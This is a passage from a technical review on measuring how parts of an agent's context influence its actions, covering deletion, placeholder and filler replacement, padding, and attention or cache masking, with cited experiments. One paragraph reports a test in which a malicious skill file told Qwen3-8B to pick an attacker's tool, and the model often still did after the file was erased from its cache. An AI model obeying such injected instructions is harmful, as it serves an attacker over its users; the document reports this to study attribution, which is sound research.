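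These values may overstate the practical problem, since τ counts a swap between two irrelevant documents as much as a swap at the top of the list. A standard measure of ranking quality, which gives more weight to the top, varied less for most of the models. For Llama 3.1 8B on scientific claims, this measure averaged 0.548 before the subtraction, with a standard deviation of 0.042 across the five orders. Scores from AT2, which learns a separate weight for each attention head, may respond differently to reordering.

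Only *PICASO* (2025) tests leave-one-out scores with and without a fixed order. It uses Mamba2, a model that compresses what it has read into a fixed-size state instead of attending back to earlier tokens. PICASO can therefore process each document separately and combine the states in a way that doesn't depend on order. Leave-one-out scores identified the relevant passage with a precision of 0.690 when the documents were joined end to end, and 0.732 when their states were combined.

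Most of the improvement probably came from how *PICASO* combines the states, although the paper attributes it to removing arbitrary order. A version of the method that still depends on order already reached a precision of 0.725, and removing that dependence added only 0.007. A plain average of the states, which also ignores order, reached just 0.629. The test doesn't show that order did much harm to the leave-one-out scores.

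### A position effect that came from the wording

An apparent effect of position can also have another cause. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) demonstrates this for chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before answering. Researchers test which steps matter by replacing some of them with incorrect ones and measuring how often a model that reads the altered reasoning still answers correctly. If errors in the last steps do the most damage, that does not necessarily mean the model depends most on late reasoning.

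Garcia used worked solutions to maths problems that ended with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of each solution lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed only the answer line, the same kind of corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. The model had mostly been reading off the stated answer, which happened to be at the end. In another set of problems, the solutions set out the important quantities early and never stated the answer. Corrupting the first third of these solutions lowered accuracy most, by 77 points.

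Larger models depended less on the answer line. When correct reasoning ended with a wrong answer, models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. The rate was 30% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and about 1% for Qwen 2.5-32B.

Position and content are also linked in an agent's trajectory. The last messages often restate a conclusion, a file name or an account number that the next tool call copies. A high leave-one-out score for such a message doesn't by itself show that the model favours recent text. Differences in wording may also explain part of leave-one-out's gap between near and distant causes in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues. To isolate the effect of position, an investigator would have to move the same message to another place in the prompt.

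### When order matters most

Order seems to have its largest effects when the content leaves the choice open. Wang's gap was widest for identical tools and vanished when only one tool could do the job. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* suggests a similar explanation for worked examples. Their order rarely affected whether maths answers were correct but could affect code, where several solutions are equally acceptable. Order can also matter when evidence conflicts. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that putting correct evidence before contradictory evidence could noticeably help the models that false evidence misled most easily, while reasoning models were generally less affected.

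An open choice doesn't always lead to a position effect. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3.6 ranked 30 items presented in several orders. Ranking quality hardly changed, and the model showed no detectable preference for any position when choosing its top item. The model could still have chosen different items under different orders, just as it could when accuracy stays the same.

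Order tends to matter more when the evidence is evenly balanced, which creates a problem for ablation. An agent may favor an action so strongly that reordering the full prompt makes no difference. Deleting the main evidence for that action removes this strong preference and may leave the remaining evidence evenly balanced. Position can then matter much more in the edited prompt than in the original.

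In an invented example, an agent chooses between issuing a refund and refusing it, and the effects of evidence and arrangement add up on the logit scale. The full prompt gives the refund a logit of 4, all of it contributed by one tool output. Deleting that output lowers the logit by 5, of which 4 comes from losing the evidence and 1 from rearranging the context.

| Prompt | Logit | Probability of refund | Log probability |
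|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 4 | 0.982 | −0.02 |
| Full prompt with an equally harmful rearrangement | 3 | 0.953 | −0.05 |
| Tool output emptied in place | 0 | 0.500 | −0.69 |
| Tool output deleted | −1 | 0.269 | −1.31 |

The output's leave-one-out score is about 1.30, of which 0.68 comes from the lost information and 0.62 from the positional confound. Yet a rearrangement of the same strength changes support under the full prompt by only 0.03. An investigator who shuffled only the full prompt would find the refund almost equally probable each time and might conclude that order didn't matter, missing a confound that makes up nearly half the score. Repeating the shuffle on the edited prompt would reveal it. Scoring in logits, as ContextCite does, would also keep the positional part at 1 out of 5, although this assumes that the effects add up, which may not hold for a real model.

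The size of an order effect measured by shuffling can't be applied directly to deletion. Deletion keeps the remaining spans in their original order, so it never moves a reliability report from first place to last, as Vashagh did. But it does shorten the prompt, and the effect of that can depend on how much text is removed. When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5-7B with unrelated prose, moving the question to the middle lowered its accuracy by 30 points at 64,000 tokens, 29 at 32,000 and 4 at 8,000. For a model like this, deleting about half of a 64,000-token prompt would probably leave this drop almost unchanged, while cutting the prompt to a few short passages could remove most of it, even if all the deleted text was irrelevant.

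## Replacing removed text with placeholders or filler

An investigator can avoid much of the rearrangement that deletion causes by putting a replacement where the removed span stood. The replacement can be a short marker such as "[output removed]", a run of padding tokens, neutral text or random text. Each keeps part of the arrangement fixed but adds something that wasn't in the prompt the agent acted on.

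### What each replacement keeps in place

In the toy prompt, when placeholders keep the slots in place, the weather report (N) scores 0 instead of −1 and the contrary record (B) scores −1 instead of −2, while the policy page (A) stays at +1. Even a one-word placeholder with a strength of 0 would be enough, because the toy's weights depend only on the slot and the number of outputs.

Real models may also respond to distances in tokens, so the length of the replacement matters. In the earlier trajectory with outputs of 200, 500, 300 and 100 tokens, replacing the second output with a five-token marker makes the third start at token 1,205 instead of 1,700, and puts the first output 405 tokens from the decision instead of 900. With deletion, these figures would be 1,200 and 400, so the marker shifts the surrounding text almost as far as deletion does. Filler of exactly 500 tokens would leave all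 the other spans where they were.

| Edit | Slots and number of spans | Token positions | New signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Changed | Changed | New neighbours, and sometimes a tool call with no output |
| Short marker | Kept | Changed almost as much as by deletion | A statement that something is missing |
| Padding tokens | Kept | Kept | A long run of a token that rarely appears inside a text |
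| Neutral text | Kept | Kept if the token counts match | The topic and wording of the new text |
| Random text | Kept | Kept if the token counts match | Disorder, and any words that happen to be relevant |

Padding tokens are special tokens that software adds to short sequences so that it can process them together with longer ones. Models normally can't attend to them, but here they stay visible because hiding them would turn the edit into attention masking. For an agent, putting any of the four replacements inside the original tool message also ensures that the tool call still has an output and preserves the usual order of message roles.

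Using the imaginary emptied prompt from the definition of the positional confound, the score under replacement is

support(full) − support(replaced) = [support(full) − support(emptied)] − [support(replaced) − support(emptied)]

The first bracket is again the effect of the lost information. The second is the effect of the replacement text, plus any positional shift that remains because the replacement and the original differ in length. Replacement thus removes the positional confound only to the extent that the new text has no effect of its own.

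For example, a marker might make the agent in the toy prompt more hesitant to issue a refund. If the marker has a strength of −0.5, the scores are:

| Output | Deleted | Replaced, strength 0 | Replaced, strength −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, weather report | −1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| A, policy page | +1 | +1 | +1.25 |
| B, contrary record | −2 | −1 | −0.5 |

The weather report now appears to support the refund as strongly as the contrary record counts against it. Subtracting a constant from every score wouldn't correct this, because the marker's effect depends on its slot. The marker adds 0.5 to the scores of N and B but only 0.25 to the score of A.

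### A direct comparison of deletion and replacement

*The Laws of Context Allocation* provides the most direct test of whether closing the gap left by deleted text matters. Liu and colleagues computed leave-one-out scores for retrieved documents both by deleting each document and by replacing it with neutral text of the same length. They then compared how quickly the measured use of documents declined as the number of documents in the prompt grew. The decline had an elasticity of −0.104 with deletion and −0.112 with replacement, so doubling the number of documents would lower measured use by 7.0% and 7.5%, respectively. Liu and colleagues conclude that the displacement of text doesn't drive their scores.

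The paper's main experiments use Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. To validate the scores, Liu and colleagues built prompts from two sets of questions with several correct answers. Each prompt contained two documents with different answers and enough other documents to reach a chosen total, up to 24. They don't report which models or how many questions produced the two slopes, or a margin of error for the difference between them. Their main estimate of the decline, −0.68, is much steeper, and they attribute differences of this kind to the rule for counting a document as used.

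Even if the two slopes are precise, their agreement is weak evidence about individual scores. An elasticity measures proportional change, so a bias of the same percentage at every prompt size doesn't affect it. If closing the gap raised measured use by 30% whether the prompt had three documents or 24, the slopes would be identical.

Liu and colleagues set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to add up to 1, which could also hide a difference between deletion scores and slot-keeping scores. In the toy prompt, this turns both sets of scores into 0, 1 and 0, although two of the three original scores differ. They also shuffled the documents in their validation prompts, so a positional effect that raised the scores of early documents and lowered those of late ones could largely cancel out in an average.

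The paper's second result, on rankings, is more informative. Across 1,200 test conditions, Liu and colleagues measured what share of the correct answers appeared in the top-ranked documents. The share was 0.792 for deletion, 0.144 higher than for a random ranking, and replacement was 0.134 better than random. Both methods therefore put useful documents near the top about equally often. But these prompts contained several documents with the same answer, and the measure gives equal credit for any of them, so the two methods could have chosen different documents. Correlating each document's deletion and replacement scores would show whether they did.

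The result also may not apply to agents. The largest prompts in the paper's main experiments had 24 documents and 5,485 tokens, or at most about 230 tokens per document. Deleting one of those documents shortens the prompt by about 4%, while deleting the 500-token output in the earlier trajectory shortens it by 24%. Agent trajectories also contain calls and outputs that need to be kept together, which retrieved documents don't.

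### Short and long replacements

Three experiments on conversations and agents replaced a message in its slot and varied only the length of the replacement. They tested whether a short marker, which preserves slots but not distances, gives the same result as full-length filler.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, used conversations in which a user reveals a task bit by bit. They replaced each of the model's earlier replies with either the word "Acknowledged" or that word repeated to match the reply's original word count. In 264 conversations, the short version raised the final answer's score by an average of 0.069 on a 0-to-1 scale, and the long version by 0.068. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two versions runs from −0.039 to 0.035, so length had at most a small average effect.

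That average could still hide many changes in individual answers. In a larger set of 1,924 conversations whose final answers were either right or wrong, the short replacement turned 303 failures into successes and 195 successes into failures, so 498 results changed for a net gain of only 108. Li and colleagues don't report how often the short and long versions led to different results in the same conversation. They also note that a word repeated hundreds of times forms a pattern of its own.

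Length made a clearer difference in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026), which studies agents that pass their work from one stage to the next. One test replaced the message from an earlier stage with a single short line, and another replaced it with filler of the same length in characters. Qwen3-14B's accuracy was 16.7 percentage points lower with the filler than with the short line (confidence interval 8.3 to 25.0 points), while the other three models showed no clear difference. Qwen3-14B also did 19.2 points worse with the filler than with a message that contained an error, so for that model, replacing a faulty message with this filler would make the faulty message look helpful.

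In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small-model agents tended to repeat a tool call that had just failed, partly because the exact text of the failed call was still in the transcript. The effect of that text measured 14.50 in natural-log units when the comparison used a short neutral tool output, and 16.64 when the neutral output had the same number of tokens as the real one. The paper treats the estimate as essentially unchanged, which is reasonable for an effect this large. But the difference of 2.14, a factor of 8.5 in probability, is larger than the entire score of 1.61 that the reservation number received in the earlier example. A difference of this size could therefore exceed the whole score of an ordinary span.

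### Markers that reveal a gap

A marker also shows the model that something is missing, which can be hard to detect after a clean deletion. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original poem, number sequence or code change and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was missing. It repeated the test on three models with a marker in each gap, either `<missing line>` or ten underscores. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of missing items that a model found with the share of its answers that were correct.

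| Model | No marker | "Missing line" | Ten underscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 83.3 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 52.1 | 46.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 62.1 | 54.5 |

The worded marker raised the scores by an average of 41.9%, or about 18 points, relative to no marker. Fu and colleagues suggest that attention needs a token to attend to, and removing text without a marker doesn't leave one. The underscores also helped a lot, even without words to explain that something was missing. This matters for Mohammadi's word-level Shapley values, which used an underscore for each absent word.

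The gains in this test show that models can use a marker as information. But the models, all from 2025 or earlier, were told to look for omissions and could compare the two versions, so the test doesn't measure how much a marker would change an agent's support for some other action. If an agent looked up a reservation and the result now reads "[output removed]", the agent may become less likely to cancel the reservation and more likely to look it up again. Both changes could occur even if the original output had contained nothing useful.

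In the file-rereading experiments by Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues, a one-line note also replaced each removed tool output. The researchers chose which outputs to remove at random, so they could compare removed and retained outputs within the same run. The agents reread removed file contents 1.5 to 5 times as often as retained ones. With half of the older outputs removed, for example, one agent later reread 27% of the removed contents and 9% of the retained ones. The missing contents probably explain much of this difference, but the note may also have prompted the agents to look again. Separating the two effects would require runs that removed outputs without leaving a note.

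The marker lets the agent see that an output was withheld. The agent should see this if the score is meant to measure what it would have done had the output been withheld, but the marker adds an unwanted effect if the score is meant to measure how much the output's contents mattered.

### Padding tokens and random text

Padding and random text don't mark an omission, but they can affect a model in other ways. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) tested two fillers while evaluating methods that score individual tokens. For each method, they replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measured the average fall in the log probability of the correct next word. Their main test replaced each selected token's internal vector with zeros, and a second test used the vector of a padding token. Both tests kept the length of the text and left the replaced positions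 visible to attention, so they don't show how filler compares with deletion.

The paper's new methods still outperformed the older ones on Llama and Qwen models, but the effect sizes changed considerably. The examples below use the method that scored highest with zero vectors and come from LAMBADA, a set of story passages in which models predict the last word.

| Model | Fall with zero vectors | Fall with padding tokens |
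|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.17 | 1.37 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.55 | 2.24 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.81 | 0.52 |

Padding itself had a particularly strong effect on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 in a translation test. Replacing randomly chosen tokens with padding lowered the log probability by 0.85, almost as much as replacing the tokens that the methods rated most important (1.02 to 1.04). Using zero vectors instead lowered it by 0.41 for random tokens and 0.87 to 1.39 for important ones. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma on the same test, the choice of filler changed which method did best.

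Liu and colleagues avoided markers for the start or end of a text because these can attract a lot of attention. But Qwen uses the same token for padding and end of text, which may help explain its larger falls. The test also replaced at most a fifth of the tokens, anywhere in the passage. Replacing a 500-token tool output would create an unbroken run of padding, which is a much stranger input.

Random text may not be a neutral control for length. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) used it to study few-shot prompts, which put worked examples before the question. The examples made the prompts five to eight times longer. Ovcharov measured how far the examples moved the model's internal state at the point where it answers, then replaced them with random text of the same length and measured again.

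Across twelve models, random text produced between 11% and 79% of the shift that real examples produced, with a median of 22%. Ovcharov attributes this portion to prompt length and subtracts it to estimate the effect of the examples' content. But random text also differs from real examples in vocabulary and sentence structure, as Ovcharov acknowledges, so the experiment can't show how much of the random text's effect comes from its length.

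Random input can also resemble evidence. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, studied models that predict whether a particular protein binds to a stretch of DNA. For the protein TBP, real binding sites received an average score of 0.745, but random DNA sequences scored 0.983. Replacing a real site with random letters would thus have suggested that the site counted against binding. These are not language models, but the result shows that random input doesn't necessarily produce a neutral output.

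### Inputs unlike the training data

These results support a general objection to replacement. A model that has never encountered anything like the edited prompt may react to the strange input and not to the loss of information. Before current language models, researchers who explained image classifiers by covering parts of a picture faced the same objection, because a classifier trained on photographs might respond to a grey square as an object. One solution was to retrain the classifier on partly covered images, but retraining a large language model for each kind of edit is rarely practical.

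Han and Kim encountered this kind of problem when they masked DNA sequences with the letter N, which stands for an unknown base. For the protein CTCF, masking a quarter of the letters, starting with those rated most important, raised the average binding score from 0.676 to 0.767. Even a sequence of only Ns scored 0.596, which still counted as predicted binding. For another protein, MAX, the fully masked sequence scored only 0.032. The same filler can therefore be close to neutral for one prediction and strongly biased for another. Han and Kim recommend scoring a fully masked input before using masking to evaluate any attribution method.

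Agents can also mistake damaged text for a real problem. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues deleted half of the outputs entirely in some runs and a random half of the tokens from every output in others. They made both kinds of deletion before the agent saw the original output, and left a note about the deletion. One agent got stuck repeating the same call in 8 of 100 runs when whole outputs were missing, and in 67 of 100 when it received fragments. In the logs, it sometimes took the fragments for corrupted files and tried to repair them. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation for the repeated calls. An agent might react similarly to random text inside a tool output.

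A short marker may be less unusual for an agent. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues list replacing old tool outputs with a placeholder among the standard ways to shorten a trajectory. The documentation for the coding agent SWE-agent covers leaving out old outputs, and Anthropic's covers clearing tool results. Models used in such systems may therefore have been trained on similar markers, although this is a guess. A marker should be less surprising if it uses the same wording as the agent's own software.

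The resemblance is limited because these systems usually clear old outputs and keep recent ones, so a marker in place of the output just before the decision may still be unfamiliar to the model. A familiar marker isn't necessarily neutral either, since the model may have learned to respond to it by fetching the missing output again.

### Equal characters and equal tokens

Filler keeps the surrounding text in place only if it has the same number of tokens as the text it replaces. Characters and words are easier to count, but matching them only approximates matching tokens. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* matched characters, and Li and colleagues matched words in their test with repeated replies, so token positions may still have shifted somewhat in both experiments.

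The mismatch can be large. One of the DNA models that Han and Kim tested combines common sequences of letters into single tokens, much as language models do with text. A stretch of 512 letters took up an average of 111.5 tokens. Masking letters one for one kept the number of letters the same but broke up these combinations:

| Letters masked | Average number of tokens |
|---|---|
| 0 | 111.5 |
| 20 | 142.3 |
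| 50 | 186.2 |
| 100 | 253.1 |
| 300 | 445.9 |

Masking 300 letters made the input four times as long in tokens. The input length did not change for a second model, which uses one token per letter.

In an agent's trajectory, the error could go in the other direction. Tool outputs often contain identifiers, file paths and numbers, which tend to need more tokens per character than ordinary prose. Suppose a 500-token output averages three characters per token and the neutral prose that replaces it averages four. A 1,500-character replacement would have only 375 tokens, so all the later text would move 125 positions earlier. To avoid this, the investigator can count the tokens in the complete edited prompt, since text on either side of a boundary can combine into different tokens. If a substitute model supplies the support values, the count should use that model's tokenizer.

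## Masking attention instead of deleting text

Replacing a span with filler of the same length keeps the surrounding text in place but gives the model new text to process. Attention masking avoids this by leaving the span's tokens in the prompt and stopping other tokens from attending to them, so the span keeps its place but contributes nothing. This comes close to the emptied prompt in the definition of the positional confound. How close depends on how the model represents position and on whether the mask applies while the model processes the prompt or only afterwards.

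### Shifts and gaps under rotary encoding

In each attention layer, every token has three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update the token at position i, the layer computes a match score between its query and the key of each token j up to position i. It turns the scores into weights and adds up the value vectors in proportion to them:

weight of j for i = exp(score(i, j)) / [exp(score(i, 0)) + exp(score(i, 1)) + … + exp(score(i, i))]

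The causal mask stops the sum at i. Masking a span works the same way, by setting the scores of its tokens to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so those tokens add nothing to the sum.

Rotary encoding acts on the score. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow through an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair rotates at its own speed. With R(m) for the rotation at position m, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, give the property that matters here:

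score(i, j) = (R(i) qᵢ) · (R(j) kⱼ) = qᵢ · R(j − i) kⱼ

The positions appear only as a difference, so shifting every token by the same amount, such as 500 positions, leaves every score unchanged.

Closing a gap of g tokens shortens the distance between every pair of tokens on opposite sides of the gap by g and leaves all other distances unchanged. In the earlier trajectory, deleting the 500-token second output reduces the distance between the first output and the decision from 900 tokens to 400. If the query and key arrows for one pair of numbers have length 1 and point the same way before rotation, their contribution to the score is the cosine of the product of the distance and the angle per token. At 0.001 radians per token, this contribution rises from cos 0.9 = 0.62 to cos 0.4 = 0.92. The third output and the decision both move 500 positions towards the start, so the rotation between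 them stays the same.

Deleting the system prompt, which comes first, would shift all the remaining text by 1,000 positions without changing the distances between its tokens. But the shift isn't quite uniform in models that put a special start token before the prompt. The start token, which often receives a large share of the attention, stays at position 0, so the rest of the text moves 1,000 positions closer to it.

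### Position from the number of visible tokens

If attention depended only on relative distance, a model would need a token's relations to other tokens to tell whether it was at position 50 or 100. Real models can tell more directly, and Ruscio and colleagues trace this to two sources.

One source of positional information is the sum in the softmax denominator, which has i + 1 terms for the token at position i. If all the scores were equal, each visible token would receive a weight of 1/5 from the token at position 4 and 1/1,601 from the token at position 1,600. The size of the weights therefore indicates how much text came before. The other source is the internal vectors from which the model computes queries and keys, because they come to differ by position. The token at position 0 can attend only to itself, so its vector at every layer is a fixed function of that token, and later tokens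 can use it as a reference point.

Ruscio and colleagues removed the causal mask from three trained models so that every token could attend to the same number of tokens. The signal of absolute position in attention fell to 9–35% of its original strength. Most of the signal occurs in roughly the first 25 tokens, because an extra term changes a short sum more than a long one. These tests used texts of 256 tokens, so the signal could be distributed differently in a long trajectory.

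Masking therefore preserves token positions but reduces the number of tokens that later tokens can attend to. With the second output masked, the decision still starts at position 2,100, so the rotation angles match the original prompt. Its first token, however, can attend to only 1,601 tokens including itself, the same number as after deletion. This mismatch is probably minor so far into a prompt, but it could matter more if the mask is near the top.

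### Masking from the first pass and masking after processing

Before a model writes anything, it processes the whole prompt and stores every token's keys and values for each layer in what engineers call the KV cache. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, study how to erase a span from this cache. They divide a processed prompt x into a prefix p, the span to erase e, and a suffix s, so that deletion turns

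x = p + e + s  into  x̃ = p + s

The stored states of the prefix are the same for both prompts. The states of the suffix differ because the model computed them while e was visible, so the timing of a mask matters.

Masking e from the first pass prevents both the suffix s and the decision from attending to it. If masking starts only after the model has processed the whole prompt, it hides e just from the tokens that follow, such as a question or the target action. The suffix keeps the states that the model computed with e visible. If e contained a reservation number, the tokens of a later output may already carry that number in their internal vectors, and the model can still use it when producing the target action.

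Li and colleagues tested how much of a file's influence survives its removal from the cache in a tool-selection task. They gave Qwen3-8B a malicious skill file (instructions that an agent loads) that told it to choose a particular wrong tool. After the model had processed the prompt, they cut the file's states out of the cache and moved the later states up to close the gap, without recomputing them. The model still failed in 72 of 100 cases, and in 53 of them it chose the attacker's tool. An attribution score based on this edit would have greatly underestimated the file's influence.

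A simpler test by Li and colleagues had more extreme results that are harder to interpret. The prompt gave two numbers for the same key, and they erased the earlier one from the cache. Llama-3.1-8B then answered correctly in 0% to 3% of cases, depending on prompt length, compared with 100% after full recomputation. But Qwen's wrong answers on this test often contained the retained number along with irrelevant ones, and not the erased number, so editing the cache had disturbed retrieval more generally. The edit also moved the later states, so the test can't separate the effects of stale states and changed positions.

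Later states can also help a model. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in blocks and write a short summary of each block before the system hides the block. The model computes the summary's stored states while the block is still visible, so they may contain more information than the summary's words. To test this, the researchers discarded the stored states after each summary and recomputed them from the prompt and summaries alone. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 66.1% to 50.8%.

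The lower figure comes from eight attempts per problem and the higher one from 64. Random variation between attempts would give the lower figure a standard error of about 3 points at most, which is too small to explain the 15-point drop. The recomputation ran on a shortened text, so a change in positions might explain part of the drop.

A second experiment in the paper doesn't have this ambiguity. Kontonis and colleagues put a random five-digit code into one block and trained a small network to read the digits from the stored states of the summaries. The network recovered 60% to 70% of the digits from the block's own summary, whose text was unrelated to the code. From the next summary, it recovered 26.7% for Qwen3-8B and 23.0% for Qwen3-32B, against 10% for guessing. The block was already hidden when the model computed that next summary, so the information must have passed through other states.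 The network's accuracy on a summary from before the block was exactly the chance rate.

### Later states and positions tested separately

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, changed the later states and the token positions in separate steps. They asked how a model should update its stored history when a fact changes. They built 600 histories from multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine two, three or four facts.

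In one history, Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, and Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. A later record changes the creator to Stanton. The answer to a question about the current employer of Abe Sapien's creator is then Pixar, but the answer to the historical question, which asks about the earlier records, is still Dark Horse Comics. Zhou and colleagues hid the outdated record about the creator. The model needs that record to answer the historical question, so its accuracy on such questions indicates how much of the record's information it can still use.

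They compared the full prompt with four edits. Two edits left the later states as they were. One masked the old records after the model had processed the prompt, and the other also closed the gap by removing the masked entries from the cache and rotating the later keys to their new positions. In the remaining two, the model computed the later states without the old records. One used a mask at the original positions, which amounts to masking from the first pass, and the other deleted the text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for 600 questions per row.

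| Question | Model | Full prompt | Masked after processing | Masked after processing, gap closed | Masked from the first pass | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | Qwen3-4B | 88.2 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 32.7 | 33.5 |
| Historical | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.8 | 80.2 | 81.3 | 60.3 | 60.0 |
| Historical | Qwen3-32B | 97.0 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 44.8 | 41.3 |
| Current | Qwen3-4B | 82.5 | 86.3 | 84.8 | 93.7 | 91.5 |
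| Current | Llama-3.2-3B | 46.0 | 66.3 | 66.8 | 69.7 | 72.2 |
| Current | Qwen3-32B | 82.0 | 84.2 | 82.5 | 95.7 | 95.0 |

Compared with masking after processing, rebuilding the later states at fixed positions lowered accuracy on historical questions by 19.8 to 41.3 points. Closing the position gap while keeping those states changed accuracy by −0.2 to +1.2 points, and all three confidence intervals include zero. On current questions, rebuilding raised the two Qwen models' accuracy by 7.3 and 11.5 points, so the old states had been interfering with the new fact. Closing the gap made no clear difference on these questions either.

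Qwen3-4B lost 85 correct historical answers when the old records were masked after processing, and 333 when they were masked from the first pass. Across all three models, masking after processing accounted for only 22% to 28% of the loss from first-pass masking. General knowledge doesn't explain the difference. On historical questions that the models got wrong without any history, they still answered 72% to 80% correctly when the old records were masked after processing, but only 32% to 57% when the records were deleted.

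In 520 of the 600 cases, the remaining text still contained the name that answers the historical question. The models had mostly lost the link that leads to the name. An agent could likewise still have an account number in its context but not the message that identifies the account's owner.

Zhou and colleagues also rebuilt only some of the later states. With Qwen3-4B, rebuilding the first 30% of the states after the masked record left historical accuracy at 75.2%. Rebuilding a random 30% lowered it to 67.2%, and rebuilding the 30% that changed most lowered it to 56.7%. Recomputing only the states right after a span is therefore not a reliable shortcut. In KVEraser's two-number test, recomputing the first 15% of the suffix after the erased span raised Llama's accuracy to only 22–31%.

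### How large the positional part was

Comparing the last two columns of the table comes closest to measuring the positional confound. The model can't read the old records in either condition, but masking keeps the remaining text at its original positions, while deletion shifts it. Historical accuracy was 32.7% with masking and 33.5% with deletion for Qwen3-4B, 60.3% and 60.0% for Llama, and 44.8% and 41.3% for Qwen3-32B. On current questions, deletion scored 2.2 points lower than masking for Qwen3-4B, 2.5 points higher for Llama, and 0.7 points lower for Qwen3-32B.

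The largest historical difference is 21 answers out of 600. Deletion reduced Qwen3-32B's correct answers by 334 in total, so if masking adequately approximates emptying the prompt, about 6% of that loss came from moving the text. Zhou and colleagues give no confidence interval for this comparison. When they repeated two of the conditions on 50 cases, accuracy changed by up to 2 points, or one answer.

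They call these contrasts descriptive and warn against treating them as a strict decomposition. Deleting text can change how the remaining text is tokenized, and states computed across a gap differ from those computed at the shorter distance, even if the gap is closed later.

Averages can also hide changes in individual answers. For Qwen3-4B, closing the gap left the number of correct historical answers at 444, with a confidence interval for the change in accuracy from −2.0 to +1.8 points. This width implies that roughly 34 answers changed, about half in each direction. Accuracy is also less sensitive than support, which can fall by a factor of two in probability without changing the answer.

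In one smaller test, closing the gap did have an effect. Each of 60 histories contained a record such as "Duration = 12 hours", followed by an update that gave the number 18 and told the model to use the earlier unit. With the old record masked after processing, Qwen3-32B still gave the complete answer, with the unit, in 36 cases. Closing the gap raised this to 40 with no answers lost, and the interval for the gain is 1.7 to 13.3 percentage points. Deleting the record and recomputing left only 3 complete answers, so the later states had again supplied most of the information the mask was meant to hide.

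All these results concern shifted token positions. The remaining records stayed in their original order, so the experiment provides no evidence about how order affects an agent's choices. Each record stated a single fact, so the gaps were probably much shorter than a typical tool output. Longer masked stretches may do more harm, as the invisible filler did in Liu's retrieval task.

### Text that refers to a masked span

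Masking irrelevant text had little effect on answers in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. In the duration test, masking an equal number of tokens in an unrelated note left at least 59 of 60 answers complete for each of eight models. In a test with long book passages, masking unrelated text changed the number of correct answers by at most three in 100.

Masking caused problems when the visible text depended on the masked text. With the whole old record masked, two Gemma 4 models failed to stop in 117 of 120 answers to the duration questions, although 103 of those answers began with the correct quantity and unit. They continued to the length limit with phrases such as "re-read", and most mentioned that something was missing. Masking only the old number and leaving its unit visible preserved every answer in all eight models. Masking a tool call's output while leaving the call visible could affect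 an agent similarly.

The same test shows that a score comparing two possible actions can have the opposite sign to one that measures support for the recorded action alone. Masking the old record increased the preference for the new quantity over the old one in all eight models, by 7 to 23 natural-log units relative to masking unrelated text. In seven of them, the log probability of the new quantity itself fell on average, but that of the old quantity fell by more.

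### Ordinal place and token position

A mask keeps each token's index, but a model may also track whether a fact came first, second or last among similar facts. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found a signal of this order in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models lists of linked items and copied the internal vector of the final token from one prompt into another.

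For example, the receiving prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. In the other prompt, the second statement is that Ann loves pie, and the question is about Ann. After the copy, the answer reveals what the vector contained:

- "jam" means that it pointed to the second statement in the list;
- "ale" means that it pointed to whatever Ann is linked to;
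- "pie" means that it pointed directly to the word "pie".

The models used all three kinds of pointer. With 20 statements, the place in the list determined the answer almost alone for the first and last statements. It accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle, where the models relied more on the other two kinds. Many of the remaining answers came from statements near the indicated place, so the models represented the place only roughly.

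Longer lists also contain more tokens. To test whether this caused the blurring, Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded lists of 3 to 19 statements with neutral sentences until each was as long as a list of 20. Rather than all behaving like the list of 20, the padded lists each behaved much like the unpadded list with the same number of statements. This suggests that the blurring depends more on the number of statements than on the number of tokens.

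Filler that brought the total to about 10,000 tokens left one small Gemma model with almost no usable signal of position for the first half of the list, except for the first statement. The padding test doesn't directly test ordinal position against token index. That would require copying the vector from a padded prompt into an unpadded one, where the second statement has a very different index. The statements were also short and nearly identical in form, while an agent's tool outputs differ enough that the agent may rely less on their position.

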